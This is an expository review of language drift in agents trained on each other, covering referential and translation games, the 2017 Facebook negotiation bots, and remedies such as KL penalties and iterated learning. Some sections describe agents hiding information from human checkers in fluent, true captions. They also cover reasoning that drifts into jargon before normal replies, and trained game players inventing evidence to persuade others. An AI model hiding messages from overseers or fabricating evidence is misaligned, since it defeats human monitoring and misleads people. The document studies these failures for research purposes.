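3. The speaker sends a caption with a probability that depends on its score.
4. Policy gradient changes only the scoring network.

One version of the reranker learns a direct score for each caption. Another, called the noisy channel, contains the speaker's own estimate of how a listener will react. It picks a caption $s$ for the target $t$ with probability

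$$\pi(s\mid u,t)\propto p(t\mid s,u)\;p(s\mid u_t),$$

where $u$ stands for both scenes and $u_t$ for the target alone. The first factor is the estimated chance that a listener who hears $s$ will pick the target, and the second is how likely the captioning network is to write $s$. As an invented example, suppose "Mike is sitting" has a caption probability of 0.6 but fits both scenes equally well, which gives $0.5\times0.6=0.30$. "Jenny is wearing a funny hat" has a caption probability of 0.4 and a 0.9 chance of leading the listener to the target, which gives 0.36. The speaker will then mention the hat slightly more often.

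The table shows how often listeners picked the right scene when the two scenes were similar. Guessing would give 50%. People made about 400 choices for each speaker. Every learning speaker in the table trained with a joint listener, except the one that learned only from captions.

| Speaker | Joint listener | Human listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Invented symbols, reward only | 98% | 50% |
| Captions only | 77% | 78% |
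| Captions, then reward | 82% | 62% |
| Captions, then reward with a KL penalty | 79% | 69% |
| Captions and reward together | 94% | 71% |
| Reranker with a direct score | 92% | 81% |
| Noisy-channel reranker | 83% | 86% |
| Human captions, selected by word overlap | 73% | 87% |

Training the captioning speaker further on reward from the game raised its score with the joint listener from 77% to 82% but lowered its score in the same game with people from 78% to 62%. The speaker with invented symbols did best with its own partner but no better than chance with people. Among the speakers that generated their own captions, only the noisy-channel reranker beat plain captioning with people by a statistically significant margin.

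Both rerankers kept their sentences close to English because the network that generated them was never trained on the reward. They can work only if at least one of the frozen network's 20 candidate sentences is suitable. Lazaridou and colleagues expect the method to do poorly with a general language model, which may never generate a sentence relevant to the scene.

### Grammar, meaning and interpretation

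The failures with human listeners had different causes, and Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish three.

Structural drift is the loss of grammar and fluency. One speaker, trained first on captioning and then on reward without a KL penalty, described a scene as "it is camping camping" and went on repeating the last word. The researchers measured this drift with the log probability that a language model, without access to the scenes, assigned to each message. A lower number means less ordinary English. The average was −442 for this speaker and about −9 for the captioning network.

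In semantic drift, a sentence may be grammatical, but its words no longer fit the scene. The reranker with a direct score wrote "the tent is in the tree" about a tent on the ground. Its writing network was frozen, so it hadn't learned a new meaning for "tree". But some of its 20 captions were false, and the scoring network could learn to give a high score to a false one that the listener had learned to interpret. The measure of drift here is the log probability of the message under a model that is also given the target, which was −8.8 for this reranker and −7.7 for the captioning network. A simpler measure counts the words a message shares with the human captions, but it also penalises true statements about things the captions leave out.

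Pragmatic drift affects what the listener concludes from a sentence. In one test the speaker said "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. People could only guess, but the joint listener picked the right scene. The two agents had evidently given the sentence an extra meaning, perhaps that the hat was yellow or that the target was the darker picture. The researchers measure this drift by subtracting the human listeners' success rate from the joint listener's. The gap is 48 points for the speaker with invented symbols, but that figure also includes the loss of grammar and literal meaning.

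### How fluent English can hide a private code

To isolate pragmatic drift, Lazaridou and colleagues had a reranker choose only among human captions of the target, so its choice was always fluent and true. They then used the reward to train progressively more of the two agents.

| What the reward could change | Joint listener | Human listeners | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker's choice of caption | 88% | 92% | −4 |
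| Also how the speaker sees the scenes | 92% | 90% | +2 |
| Also how the listener sees the scenes | 96% | 88% | +8 |

The agents understood each other better as more of their parts adapted, but people understood the speaker slightly less well. If each figure for people again comes from 400 choices, their fall from 92% to 88% is just short of statistical significance. The joint listener's rise from 88% to 96% is clearer evidence that the agents were using something in the captions that people didn't.

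A speaker's choice of sentence can carry information that the sentence itself doesn't. Suppose five true captions are available, and the two agents have learned to use captions about Mike when the target is the darker scene and captions about Jenny when it is the lighter one. Telling two scenes apart takes one bit of information, and a free choice among five captions can carry up to $\log_2 5\approx2.3$ bits. Someone who checks the transcripts will find correct grammar and true descriptions, but the transcripts don't show how the speaker chooses captions or how the listener interprets them, which is the private part of the code.

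The surest way to find such a code is to test the agent with a different partner. A person is the best choice, but Lazaridou and colleagues found that success with the fixed listener also predicted success with people. Training speakers with the fixed listener from the start prevented the two from adapting to each other. It raised the direct-score reranker's success with people from 81% to 86%, but success fell from 71% to 68% for the speaker that learned captioning and the game together. Even after this training, the direct-score reranker did better with the fixed listener (93%) than with people.

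### The bots that Facebook "shut down"

In the summer of 2017, newspapers reported that Facebook had shut down two bots because they had invented their own language. Lewis and colleagues had built the bots to negotiate over how to divide books, hats and balls. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, recalls the *Telegraph* headline "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language" and others that called the episode creepy. Many reports suggested that the company had acted out of fear.

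The bots had drifted from English, but nobody stopped the project because of it. Dhruv Batra worked on both the negotiation bots and the image-guessing bots. According to BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, he wrote in a July 31 post that the coverage was "clickbaity and irresponsible" for treating a change in an experiment's parameters as unplugging an AI. Slashdot's *Facebook's AI Keeps Inventing Languages That Humans Can't Understand* quotes his earlier explanation of the drift: "There was no reward to sticking to English language." A Facebook spokesperson told eWEEK, in *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry*, that the researchers stopped the bots from using a private language because it "wasn't what they set out to investigate". They wanted bots that could negotiate with people, so they kept one partner fixed and continued the research.

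Even the corrected story may overstate what the bots did. Kahn describes their messages as an efficient shorthand, in which "i i can i i i everything else" meant roughly "I'll have three, and you have everything else". But both versions have eight words, and the bots' reward didn't favour short messages. The repeated words may have stood for a number, or they may have been a loss of grammar like "camping camping". We can't tell which from a transcript alone. One test of whether messages carry information is to swap them between games and see whether the listener does worse. When Capone gave the executor a message from another episode, the share of grid cells it got right fell from 81% to 36%, so those symbols did carry information.

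A similar story appeared in early 2026, when bots on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, seemed to ask for private channels. Batra told Kahn that it felt like "that same movie" again. But Kahn points out that the Moltbook bots were finished language models whose weights no longer changed, so training on each other could not have produced the posts. Their training text included plenty of science fiction and probably the 2017 press coverage.

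### What is known about language models

Few researchers have measured drift in language models that train on each other, although such training has become more common. In the most direct recent test, a small pilot by Capone, two copies of the half-billion-parameter language model Qwen2.5 played the grid game. Their code collapsed to an uninformative message in all eight runs with the plain reward, including the four that began with single-step rules. With an extra reward for messages that depend on what the speaker sees, seven of eight evaluated versions had an informative code, and these seven solved 6–8% of new three-step rules. The pilot shows that pretrained language models can end up with uninformative codes, as small networks can. It doesn't measure drift from English, because the models communicated in invented symbols.

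Projects that do use English usually report success at the game. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Liu and Xia (2025) trained language models to discuss who the hidden killer is in a game based on *Among Us*. The models get more reward for a message that makes the other innocent players surer of the killer's identity. Those players are learning to interpret messages at the same time, so a private code can develop. The trained teams won twice as often as teams with ordinary reward training. Their discussions contained recognisable accusations and evidence, but that doesn't rule out the kind of agreement that lay behind "Mike has a hat".

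Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied how the behaviour of a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, changed as it learned Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate in messages. The training had no KL penalty. The behaviours they found included switching between languages, producing degenerate outputs and posing as Napoleon. They didn't measure how far the model had moved from human language.

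There is better evidence about single models that reason in writing before they answer. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define drift as

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big],$$

where $P$ gives the probability that a person would write a certain piece of reasoning and answer for the problem $x$. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero if the model's probabilities equal the human ones, and it grows without limit as the model stops producing things that people write. Sullivan and Koller prove that a reward for correct final answers sets no upper limit on this drift, whereas continued imitation of a fixed dataset does. The reason is the same as in the games. The reward depends on the answer, so any reasoning that leads to it will do.

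The proof shows only that unlimited drift is possible. To measure drift in practice, the researchers trained three small models on school mathematics problems, by imitation or by reward. Other models then read part of the reasoning, without the problem, and guessed the answer it was leading to. For Llama and Gemma, which had to learn something new, the readers did worse with the reasoning of reward-trained models, which indicates drift. For Qwen there was almost no difference. Qwen could already solve most of the problems it would later get right, and its training largely taught it to stop after answering.

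The researchers also had models read the work of other models trained the same way from the same starting weights, but with different random seeds. With both Llama and Gemma, reward-trained models understood each other less well than imitation-trained ones did. Each run had apparently drifted in its own direction. Jointly trained pairs may well do the same, since a pair's code depends on chance events in its training, but this experiment didn't include such pairs.

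Similar drift occurs in much larger models. Belshaw's *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?* quotes an Anthropic report on the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In a few training environments, their long reasoning filled up with invented jargon, odd punctuation and emojis. The models typically returned to more normal language shortly before using a tool or replying to a person.

Agents can also drift from English without any change to their weights. In *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026), pairs of already trained language models treated a fictional alien patient. One agent saw the symptoms, the other had the treatment manual, and every character they sent used up a second of the patient's time. With 2,000 seconds per round and no discussion between rounds, the messages had a mean perplexity of 320 under an English language model. With 150 seconds and a discussion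 after each round, it rose to 1,700, and people could no longer follow the messages. The agents openly agreed on abbreviations between rounds because long messages took too much of the patient's time. This makes the drift easier to detect than drift through training, which leaves no such discussion to read.

Drifting from ordinary English doesn't always hurt communication with people. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) describes speakers that were rewarded for success and penalized for length, and learned to refer to the same pictures in fewer words over repeated games. Human listeners responded faster to them than to speakers without this training. People also shorten their expressions when they talk repeatedly about the same thing, and the listeners in these games could follow each step of the shortening.

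## Methods that keep the agents' language human

Joint training rewards agents for succeeding at a task, whether or not they use English to do it. Developers have tried four ways to keep the agents' language human: continuing to train them on human sentences, penalising them for moving away from the pretrained model, controlling which partners they practise with, and periodically replacing them with student models that imitate them. Comparing these methods requires measuring how far the language has drifted, which is hard in most conversations because many different sentences would be good English at any given point.

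### A translation game that measures drift

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, solved this problem with a translation game. One agent, the writer, translates a French caption into an English message. The other agent, the reader, sees only the message and translates it into German. The researchers had 30,000 photographs with captions in all three languages, so they knew what both the English and the German should be. In training they scored only the German, and they used the English captions solely to check how far the messages had drifted.

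Both agents first learned to translate by training on transcripts of TED talks. In the game, the reader learned to produce the correct German caption by supervised learning. The writer learned by policy gradient, with the reward $\log p(\text{German}\mid\text{message})$, the log probability that the reader assigned to that caption. The researchers scored both languages with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how many short word sequences in a translation also occur in a reference translation.

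Joint training raised the German score from 16.3 to 24.5 and cut the English score from 27.2 to 12.4. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, the writer produced "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated the last word five times. The reader still recovered an older man looking at the table, but in a shirt instead of a jacket. In one pair, "punk" had come to mean a child, which it never meant in the training texts. The writer used it in 15 of the 35 cases where the human caption had "child".

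### Human examples during training

The simplest remedy is to go on imitating people while the agents practise, as Lewis and colleagues did with one supervised update for every four reinforcement updates. In its general form, training minimises

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{imitation}},$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ falls as the agents do better at the game, $L_{\text{imitation}}$ falls as human sentences become more probable under the agent's policy, and $\alpha$ sets the balance.

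In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) tried several values of $\alpha$ in the translation game. They replaced policy gradient with a method that passes the reader's error back through the message to the writer. Without protection against drift, their pair gained 11.32 BLEU points in German and lost 10.2 in English. The table reports each run at its best German score, where the unprotected pair's English loss was nearly 15 points. The last column shows how often a separate network could use the English message to pick the right photograph out of 20.

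| Training | German | English | Photograph found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 15.7 | 29.4 | 21.9% |
| Task only | 27.1 | 14.5 | 9.7% |
| Task and imitation, $\alpha=0.1$ | 27.4 | 19.2 | 13.6% |
| Task and imitation, $\alpha=1$ | 27.4 | 29.7 | 23.7% |
| Task and imitation, $\alpha=5$ | 24.6 | 30.8 | 23.5% |

With a weight of $\alpha=1$, the two agents kept their English and did no worse on the task. With a weight ten times smaller, their English deteriorated, and a weight five times larger lowered the German score by almost 3 points. Developers have to find the right weight by trial and error, and in a game with no reference captions they would have trouble telling when they had found it.

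The balance may also fail later in training. In a second 2020 paper, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues trained for longer and saw the English score collapse suddenly after about 150,000 steps. Raising $\alpha$ only delayed the collapse and lowered the German score. At about the time of the collapse, the weight changes that would have improved the task began to point away from those that would have improved imitation. The researchers suspect a mismatch between the human sentences, which came from talks, and the game, which was about captions, but they did not establish the cause.

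The order of the two kinds of training also matters. Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interaction Between Supervision and Self-Play in Emergent Communication*, found that the same number of human examples helped more before self-play than after it. Some researchers had hoped to use the opposite order, letting agents invent a language first and then teaching them a human one.

They show why with a game in which ten words have to name ten types of object and the human examples cover only four of the words. Agents that started with the examples learned those four, and self-play then matched the remaining words to the remaining types. Agents that started with self-play had already given all ten words a meaning. The examples then corrected only the four words they covered, so two words could end up naming the same type.

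In a harder game, a listener had to use a caption to pick the right photograph out of ten. Alternating between imitation and self-play worked much better than switching once from imitation to self-play. Most rounds of self-play made the listener worse at understanding human captions, but the next round of imitation more than made up for the loss. The captions used a vocabulary of only 100 words, so a different schedule might work best for fuller English.

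### A charge for leaving the pretrained model

The KL penalty doesn't need human sentences during practice. Developers keep a frozen copy of the pretrained model, called the reference model, and subtract a charge from the agent's reward when its word probabilities move away from the copy's. For a message $y$ of $T$ words in context $x$, the penalised reward is

$$r-\beta\,\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big],$$

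where $y_{<t}$ stands for the words before $y_t$ and $\beta$ sets the size of the charge. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which describes a language model for research on catalysts, uses this averaged form to prevent "language degradation" and answers that exploit the reward.

Suppose a writer uses "punk" for a child with probability 0.8, where the reference model gives it 0.001. The log ratio for this word is $\ln 800\approx6.7$. If the other nine words of the message are as likely as under the reference model, the average is 0.67, and with $\beta=0.1$ the penalty is 0.067. In a game where a win earns 1 point, the code word still increases the total reward if it raises the chance of winning by more than 6.7 percentage points. A larger $\beta$ would make the penalty exceed the gain, but would also discourage useful changes, such as asking a question that people seldom ask.

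Penalizing the speaker for diverging from a reference model does little to discourage a code based on which true caption it chooses. If the reference model assigns equal probability to five captions, a speaker that always picks a particular one has a divergence of only $\ln5\approx1.6$ over the whole message, or 0.16 per word if the caption has ten words. A penalty on the speaker's words also does not limit how the listener interprets them. In tests by Lazaridou and colleagues, reward training made the captioning speaker less successful with people, and the penalty recovered less than half of that loss.

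Lu and colleagues point out that mixed-in imitation and the KL penalty measure the same kind of distance in opposite directions. Write $p$ for the agent's distribution over sentences and $q$ for the human or pretrained one. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=-\mathbb E_q[\log p]+\text{constant},\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=-\mathbb E_p[\log q]-H(p).$$

Minimising the left expression is imitation, which keeps human sentences probable for the agent. Minimising the right expression makes the agent avoid sentences that are improbable under $q$, and the entropy $H(p)$ adds a bonus for variety. Lu and colleagues tested the second kind of penalty in the translation game, where it did worse on both German and English than training with no protection. They attribute this to the variety bonus, because removing it improved the results. But their $q$ was a general model of English captions that did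 not receive the French sentence as input. The usual reference model receives the same input as the agent, so this failure is weak evidence against the penalty in its usual form.

Without the bonus for variety, what remains is a reward for fluent English. Lee and colleagues had already added such a reward, along with another for describing the right picture:

$$R=\log p(\text{German}\mid\text{message})+\beta_1\log p_{\text{LM}}(\text{message})+\beta_2\log p_{\text{G}}(\text{image}\mid\text{message}).$$

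A language model gives $p_{\text{LM}}$, and a network trained to match captions with photographs gives $p_{\text{G}}$. The agents never see the photograph, which is used only to score the message.

| Writer's reward | German | English |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 16.3 | 27.2 |
| Task only | 24.5 | 12.4 |
| Task and image | 26.2 | 14.2 |
| Task and fluency | 27.7 | 23.6 |
| Task, fluency and image | 28.1 | 24.8 |

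The fluency reward accounted for most of the benefit, but it doesn't measure whether a message is true. Lee and colleagues give the example that when the intended message is about two elephants and a lion, "Democracy is a political system" would still be perfectly fluent. Writers trained with this reward also overused quotation marks, which are common in the texts the language model was trained on. The image reward helped to preserve nouns and verbs in particular, and with all three rewards the researchers no longer found words with swapped meanings, such as "punk".

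Keeping the messages close to English also improved the German translations. The reader could already translate English, and the extra rewards steered the writer away from codes it would have had to teach the reader from scratch. However, the method needs a picture for every message, and a picture can't show whether a seller's promise of free delivery is true.

### Fixed partners and several partners

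An agent's language can't drift if the agent is frozen during training. When Lee and colleagues froze the writer and trained only the reader, the English stayed as it was and the German score reached 22.4, compared with 24.5 for unprotected joint training. In the experiments by Lu and colleagues the gap was larger, 22.0 compared with 27.1. Freezing one side gave up between a quarter and almost half of the improvement from joint training. Negotiation training usually freezes the partner instead, which leaves the speaker free to drift.

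Another method lets all the agents learn but gives each one several partners. In *Community Regularization of Visually-Grounded Dialog*, Agarwal, Gurumurthy and colleagues (2018) reasoned that people keep to a common language because they have to talk to a whole community, and inventing a separate language for each acquaintance would be very inefficient. They tested the idea in Das and colleagues' image-guessing game.

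The researchers first trained a questioner and an answerer to imitate human dialogues, then made copies. In one version, a single questioner played with three answerers, and in another, three questioners played with a single answerer. For each batch of photographs, the program picked one of the three at random. The chosen pair held ten rounds of dialogue and learned from the rewards. If the questioner works out a code with one answerer, the code fails with the other two, and the questioner loses reward in about two-thirds of its games.

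The researchers tested the answerers on human questions and scored them by the reciprocal of the rank they gave the human answer among 100 candidates. They also asked 61 people to rank the dialogues of four systems from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), on a total of 102 photographs.

| Training | Reciprocal rank | Question relevance | Question grammar | Answer relevance | Answer grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
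| Imitation only | 0.610 | 1.97 | 2.16 | 2.09 | 2.20 |
| One questioner, one answerer | 0.459 | 3.57 | 3.67 | 3.77 | 3.75 |
| One questioner, three answerers | 0.601 | 2.20 | 2.24 | 2.28 | 2.05 |
| Three questioners, one answerer | 0.590 | 2.24 | 1.91 | 1.84 | 1.98 |

The single pair came last on these four measures and on the other two, which rated the overall coherence of the dialogue from each bot's side. Agarwal and colleagues quote the question "do you recognize the guy and age is the adult?" and the answer "you couldn't be late teens, his" as an example of dialogue that carries information but makes little sense. The groups with several partners were about level with the bots trained only by imitation. They also kept the benefit of reinforcement learning, as their guesses stayed steady over the ten rounds while those of the imitation-trained bots got worse with every round.

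Fewer updates may explain part of this result. All the systems trained for the same number of passes through the data, so each of three answerers got only about a third of the updates that a lone answerer got, and had less opportunity to drift. This can't explain all of it, because the single answerer with three questioners got the full number and still scored 0.590. But its questioners learned more slowly than usual, which made them a little like fixed partners. A group could also drift together. All the copies start from the same weights and so share the same errors, and nothing in the reward stops them from settling on a new code that the whole group understands.

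The poor result for the single pair conflicts with Das and colleagues' original 2017 work on this game, in which the jointly trained bots kept to English that people could use to find the right photograph. Agarwal and colleagues followed the same curriculum, but their bots still drifted into ungrammatical sentences. Longer training can't explain the drift, since Das and colleagues trained for five more passes. But the networks differed, and Agarwal and colleagues credited each exchange with later rewards as well as its own. The tests differed too. People can often find a photograph from broken English, and ranking last doesn't show how bad the dialogue is. The fall in reciprocal rank is harder to dismiss, because the original bots' score had barely moved, so the curriculum evidently protects only some networks.

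### Many tasks with one listener

The partners in a community can also have different goals. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) studies pairs in which an instructor gives commands in English and an executor carries them out. It begins with a game small enough to solve by hand. The instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends "push red" or "push blue". The executor then pushes a button, and the right one is red for the triangle and blue for the square.

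Let $\theta_I$ be the probability that the instructor sends the command that is correct in English, and $\theta_E$ the probability that the executor obeys a command as an English speaker would. Training on the shared reward then changes the two in proportion to

$$\Delta\theta_I\propto\theta_E-\tfrac12,\qquad \Delta\theta_E\propto\theta_I-\tfrac12 .$$

Suppose the executor starts at 0.6 and the instructor at 0.3. The instructor is usually wrong, so the executor earns more reward by doing the opposite of each instruction. At first, $\theta_E$ falls twice as fast as $\theta_I$ rises, but both end at 0, where "push red" means blue. Jacob and colleagues prove that this happens whenever $\theta_I+\theta_E$ starts below 1, even if the executor initially interpreted English fairly well.

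They then added a second task in which the right buttons are swapped. It has its own instructor, with its own probability $\theta_{I2}$ of sending "push red" for the triangle, but the two tasks share one executor. The executor's probability of obeying English now changes in proportion to $\theta_{I1}-\theta_{I2}$. If both instructors start at 0.3, their effects on the executor cancel out, and its probability stays at 0.6 at first. Because the executor obeys English more often than not, each instructor earns more reward by learning the English commands for its own task. The instructors' probabilities then move apart, and the executor's rises to 1. The proof covers agents that each have one adjustable number, two tasks that are exact mirror images, and instructors that start out identical.

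For a more realistic test, the researchers used a strategy game in which players build armies of swordsmen, archers, dragons and other units. The instructor picked from the 500 commands that human players had used most often, so only the meaning of the commands could drift. After ordinary joint training, the executor sometimes built spearmen when told to build swordsmen. Spearmen are slightly stronger in this game, so training rewarded the misunderstanding. Other agents trained on three versions of the game in which the units had different strengths, with a separate instructor for each version and one shared executor.

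To detect drift, the researchers paired each executor with an instructor that had only learned to imitate people. The executor trained on one version of the game won 48.4% of these games, and the one trained on three versions won 60.7%. However, the three-version executor had also practised on three times as many games. When the single-version executor got the same amount of practice, it won 59.2%. With three other unfamiliar instructors, the three-version executor led by 2 to 4 percentage points at equal amounts of practice. Varied tasks do seem to reduce drift, but in this game much of the apparent benefit came from extra practice.

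### Students that imitate their teachers

Lu and colleagues proposed seeded iterated learning in the first of their two papers. The method is based on theories of how human languages evolve. In these theories, each generation learns its language from a limited sample of what the previous generation said. Exceptions are harder to learn from a small sample than regular patterns, so they tend to disappear.

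1. Copy the current writer and reader, the students, to create two teachers.
2. Train the teachers together on the task for 4,000 steps. They get better at it and begin to drift.
3. Have the teacher writer translate French captions into English, always choosing the likeliest next word.
4. Train the student writer to imitate these translations, but only for 200 steps.
5. Freeze the student writer and train the student reader on the task for 300 steps, so that it adapts to the new messages.
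6. Start again from step 1 with the improved students.

With seeded iterated learning, the English score ended where it started, at 29.4, and the German score rose 12.6 points to 28.3. Training with human examples at $\alpha=1$ gave 29.7 and 27.4, so the advantage over well-tuned imitation is small. But seeded iterated learning needs no human sentences after pretraining, which helps when human data are scarce or cover a different subject.

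Several checks support the explanation. In most generations, a language model assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to its teacher's. When the researchers switched partway from the method to ordinary joint training, the English score began to fall immediately. In a simpler game, they had students copy the teacher's full word probabilities instead of its most likely sentences. Long imitation did more harm this way, presumably because the probabilities passed on the teacher's quirks as well. The length of the teachers' practice also matters, since teachers that practise for too long have already drifted by the time the students imitate them.

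A stable score is less impressive if the English was poor to begin with. When translating a French sentence about a man in a harness climbing a rock wall, the pretrained writer produced "a man named after a rock man". The writer trained with seeded iterated learning produced "a man that the datawall of the datad". Lu and colleagues say that drift persists with rare words because the student has few examples to learn from. They also asked 22 people to compare pairs of English translations alongside the French original. These people preferred the seeded iterated learning translation to the unprotected writer's in 88% of cases, but preferred a human translation to the seeded iterated learning one in 77%.

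The method also makes the agents worse at predicting what people write, because the students learn only from other agents. The second paper therefore combines it with mixed-in human examples. The teachers train on $L_{\text{task}}+\alpha L_{\text{imitation}}$, and the students still imitate only their teachers. This supervised version avoided the late collapse and had the highest English score at the end of training. It predicted human translations better than plain seeded iterated learning, but less well than mixed-in examples alone. Adding human sentences to the students' training data worked less well and needed careful tuning, perhaps because the students then had to learn from two different kinds of English.

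Lowe and colleagues trained 50 pairs of agents from different random starting weights, then trained a single student network to reproduce the predictions of all 50. The student interpreted human captions more accurately than agents from a single run. A vote among all 50 did better still, but it requires running 50 networks for every prediction.

### What language-model training has kept

Nearly all of these experiments used small recurrent networks. Language models start with far better English, which removes one cause of drift, but their reward still does not depend on wording. The KL penalty is the most visible of the earlier methods still in use, for instance in the spy game of *Vision-Zero*. Mixed-in supervision, frozen partners, and cycles of play and imitation are also still used, often in altered form. Konyushkova and colleagues repeated the main steps of seeded iterated learning but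 had the model imitate only its own winning conversations.

The clearest evidence that language models still need methods to keep their language human comes from Sarkar and colleagues' *Among Us* experiment. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model and describe three ways in which its discussions broke down.

When the KL penalty was too small, every model trained by reinforcement learning began producing random words instead of English within a few rounds of training, and it stopped improving at the game. The researchers had to tune the weight of the penalty carefully.

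Even with the penalty, the innocent players sometimes learned to say nothing when all of them trained together. Then only the impostor spoke, and the others voted it out. This strategy won nearly every game at first, but it would have failed against an impostor that knew the convention or with a teammate that didn't. The researchers fixed this by freezing one innocent player, so that the others could not rely on a convention it had never learned.

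In the third kind of breakdown, the models used the codes for game moves during their discussions, because reinforcement learning had made those codes more likely everywhere. The researchers countered this by also training the models to predict the next text the game would show them. This is a form of mixed-in supervision in which the examples come from the game instead of from people.

With all three protections, the discussions stayed in English, but the players often made up evidence to persuade the others to vote against the real impostor. An invented sighting can be as fluent and as likely under the pretrained model as a true one, so none of the protections discourages it. A reward for accuracy, like the image reward in the translation game, might discourage it. Sarkar and colleagues consider made-up evidence dangerous outside the game and recommend work on training for truthfulness.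 Their results come from games against program-controlled impostors, so they don't show how well people would understand the trained players.

Limiting language drift may also limit what an agent can achieve. Sullivan and Koller prove that for any cap on drift, some looser cap allows a higher maximum reward. They connect this result with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose developers penalised it for mixing English and Chinese. The penalty made the model's reasoning easier to read but worsened its results.

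The theorem doesn't establish how large the loss is, and Sullivan and Koller have not yet tested it experimentally. Their definition of drift is also very broad. The best possible policy always gives the answer most likely to be correct, while people sometimes give others, so a model that merely stopped making human mistakes would count as having drifted. A lower maximum score also doesn't always mean a lower score in practice, because training rarely finds the best possible policy. In the translation game, the agents produced better German when they were rewarded for fluent, accurate English than when they were not.

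## Whether gains between bots carry over to people

An agent that still writes good English after training may be no more useful to people than it was before. Researchers check this with five kinds of test.

| Test | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the training partner | Whether training raised the reward | Codes and tricks that work only on this partner |
| Score with an unfamiliar bot | Whether success depends on conventions shared with one partner | Weaknesses common to all bots trained on the same data |
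| Likeness to recorded human replies | Whether the agent still says what people say | Good replies that nobody happened to give, and the effect of the agent's errors on later turns |
| People reading transcripts | Whether the messages inform a person | How the agent copes with what a person says |
| People taking part | Whether a person and the agent succeed together | Small differences, and any skill in the role that the person takes over |

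An agent's score with its training partner is the easiest to measure, but it can be badly misleading. The 2017 negotiator with both improvements nearly always reached a deal with a bot but often failed to reach one with people.

A common compromise is to have people read the bots' conversations. In *Enhancing Visual Dialog Questioner with Entity-based Strategy Learning and Augmented Guesser* (2021), six postgraduate students each read 50 image-guessing conversations per system and tried to pick the hidden photograph out of 16, five of which closely resembled it. The new system's conversations helped them more than those of earlier bots, but less than conversations between people.

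### People questioning a trained answerer

*Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games* (Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues, 2017) reports the best-known live test. Three of the five researchers behind the image-guessing bots were on the team. People took the questioner's place and played with one of two answerers, one trained only by imitation and the other also by reinforcement learning with a questioner bot.

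1. The player saw a pool of photographs and a computer-written caption of the secret one, and made a first guess.
2. For nine rounds, the player typed a question, read the answer and picked the likeliest photograph.
3. After the last round, the player clicked on one photograph after another until the secret one turned up.

The number of clicks in the last step gives the rank of the secret photograph. Players came from Mechanical Turk and earned \$5 for ten games, plus up to \$3 in bonuses for good guesses. Each person could take part only once, because players who get to know a bot learn to predict its answers. Twenty-eight people played with each answerer, for a total of 560 games, all with the same ten pools.

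Players needed 6.86 guesses on average with the imitation-trained answerer and 7.19 with the one trained by reinforcement learning. The mean reciprocal rank, where higher is better, was 0.27 with the first and 0.25 with the second. Both results were slightly worse with reinforcement learning, but the differences are well within the margin of error (p = 0.44). If the two answerers were equally good, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 44% of the time.

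The players also rated their partner from 1 to 5 on accuracy, consistency, detail, fluency, and how well it understood the image and their questions. None of the six ratings differed significantly between the answerers.

Neither answerer helped much. The teams did only about 25% better than random guessing, which would have taken about nine guesses, and some of that advantage must have come from the caption. About a quarter of the people who started didn't finish their ten games, and the researchers discarded the games those people had played, so the results wouldn't show it if one answerer drove more people away.

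### The answerer had little to lose

Chattopadhyay and colleagues concluded that progress between bots "does not seem predictive" of progress with people, and later papers cite the experiment for this conclusion. It assumes that the answerer had become better at playing with bots. The researchers also had bots play with the same pools, and the bots' results, again measured by average number of guesses, cast doubt on that assumption.

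| Questioner | With the imitation-trained answerer | With the answerer trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| Bot trained by imitation | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Bot trained by reinforcement learning | 4.7 | 4.7 |

Replacing both bots with their trained versions lowers the number of guesses from 5.6 to 4.7. Replacing only the questioner lowers it just as much, so training the answerer makes no further difference once the questioner has improved. Replacing only the answerer lowers it to 5.3. In the games with people, a person replaced the questioner, so those games did not include the bot that had improved most.

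The experiment was also probably too small to detect the gain of 0.3 guesses seen between bots, even if it had carried over completely to people. The 95% margins of error for the two human averages are 0.53 and 0.55, which gives a margin of about $\sqrt{0.53^2+0.55^2}\approx0.76$ for the difference. The trained answerer could therefore be anywhere from 0.4 guesses better for people to 1.1 guesses worse.

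This fits the earlier results of Das and colleagues, in which joint training barely improved the answerer's ranking of human answers. People who read the trained pair's transcripts did learn more from them, but training had changed both bots, so the improvement may have come from the questions.

Reinforcement learning did not make this answerer noticeably more useful to people, and a pair's better score doesn't mean that both bots have improved. The experiment can't show that a gain made between bots disappeared with people, because the answerer had hardly gained anything. The researchers chose to test the answerer because answerers are more likely to work with people, for instance by describing pictures to someone who can't see them. They left testing the trained questioner with people for future work.

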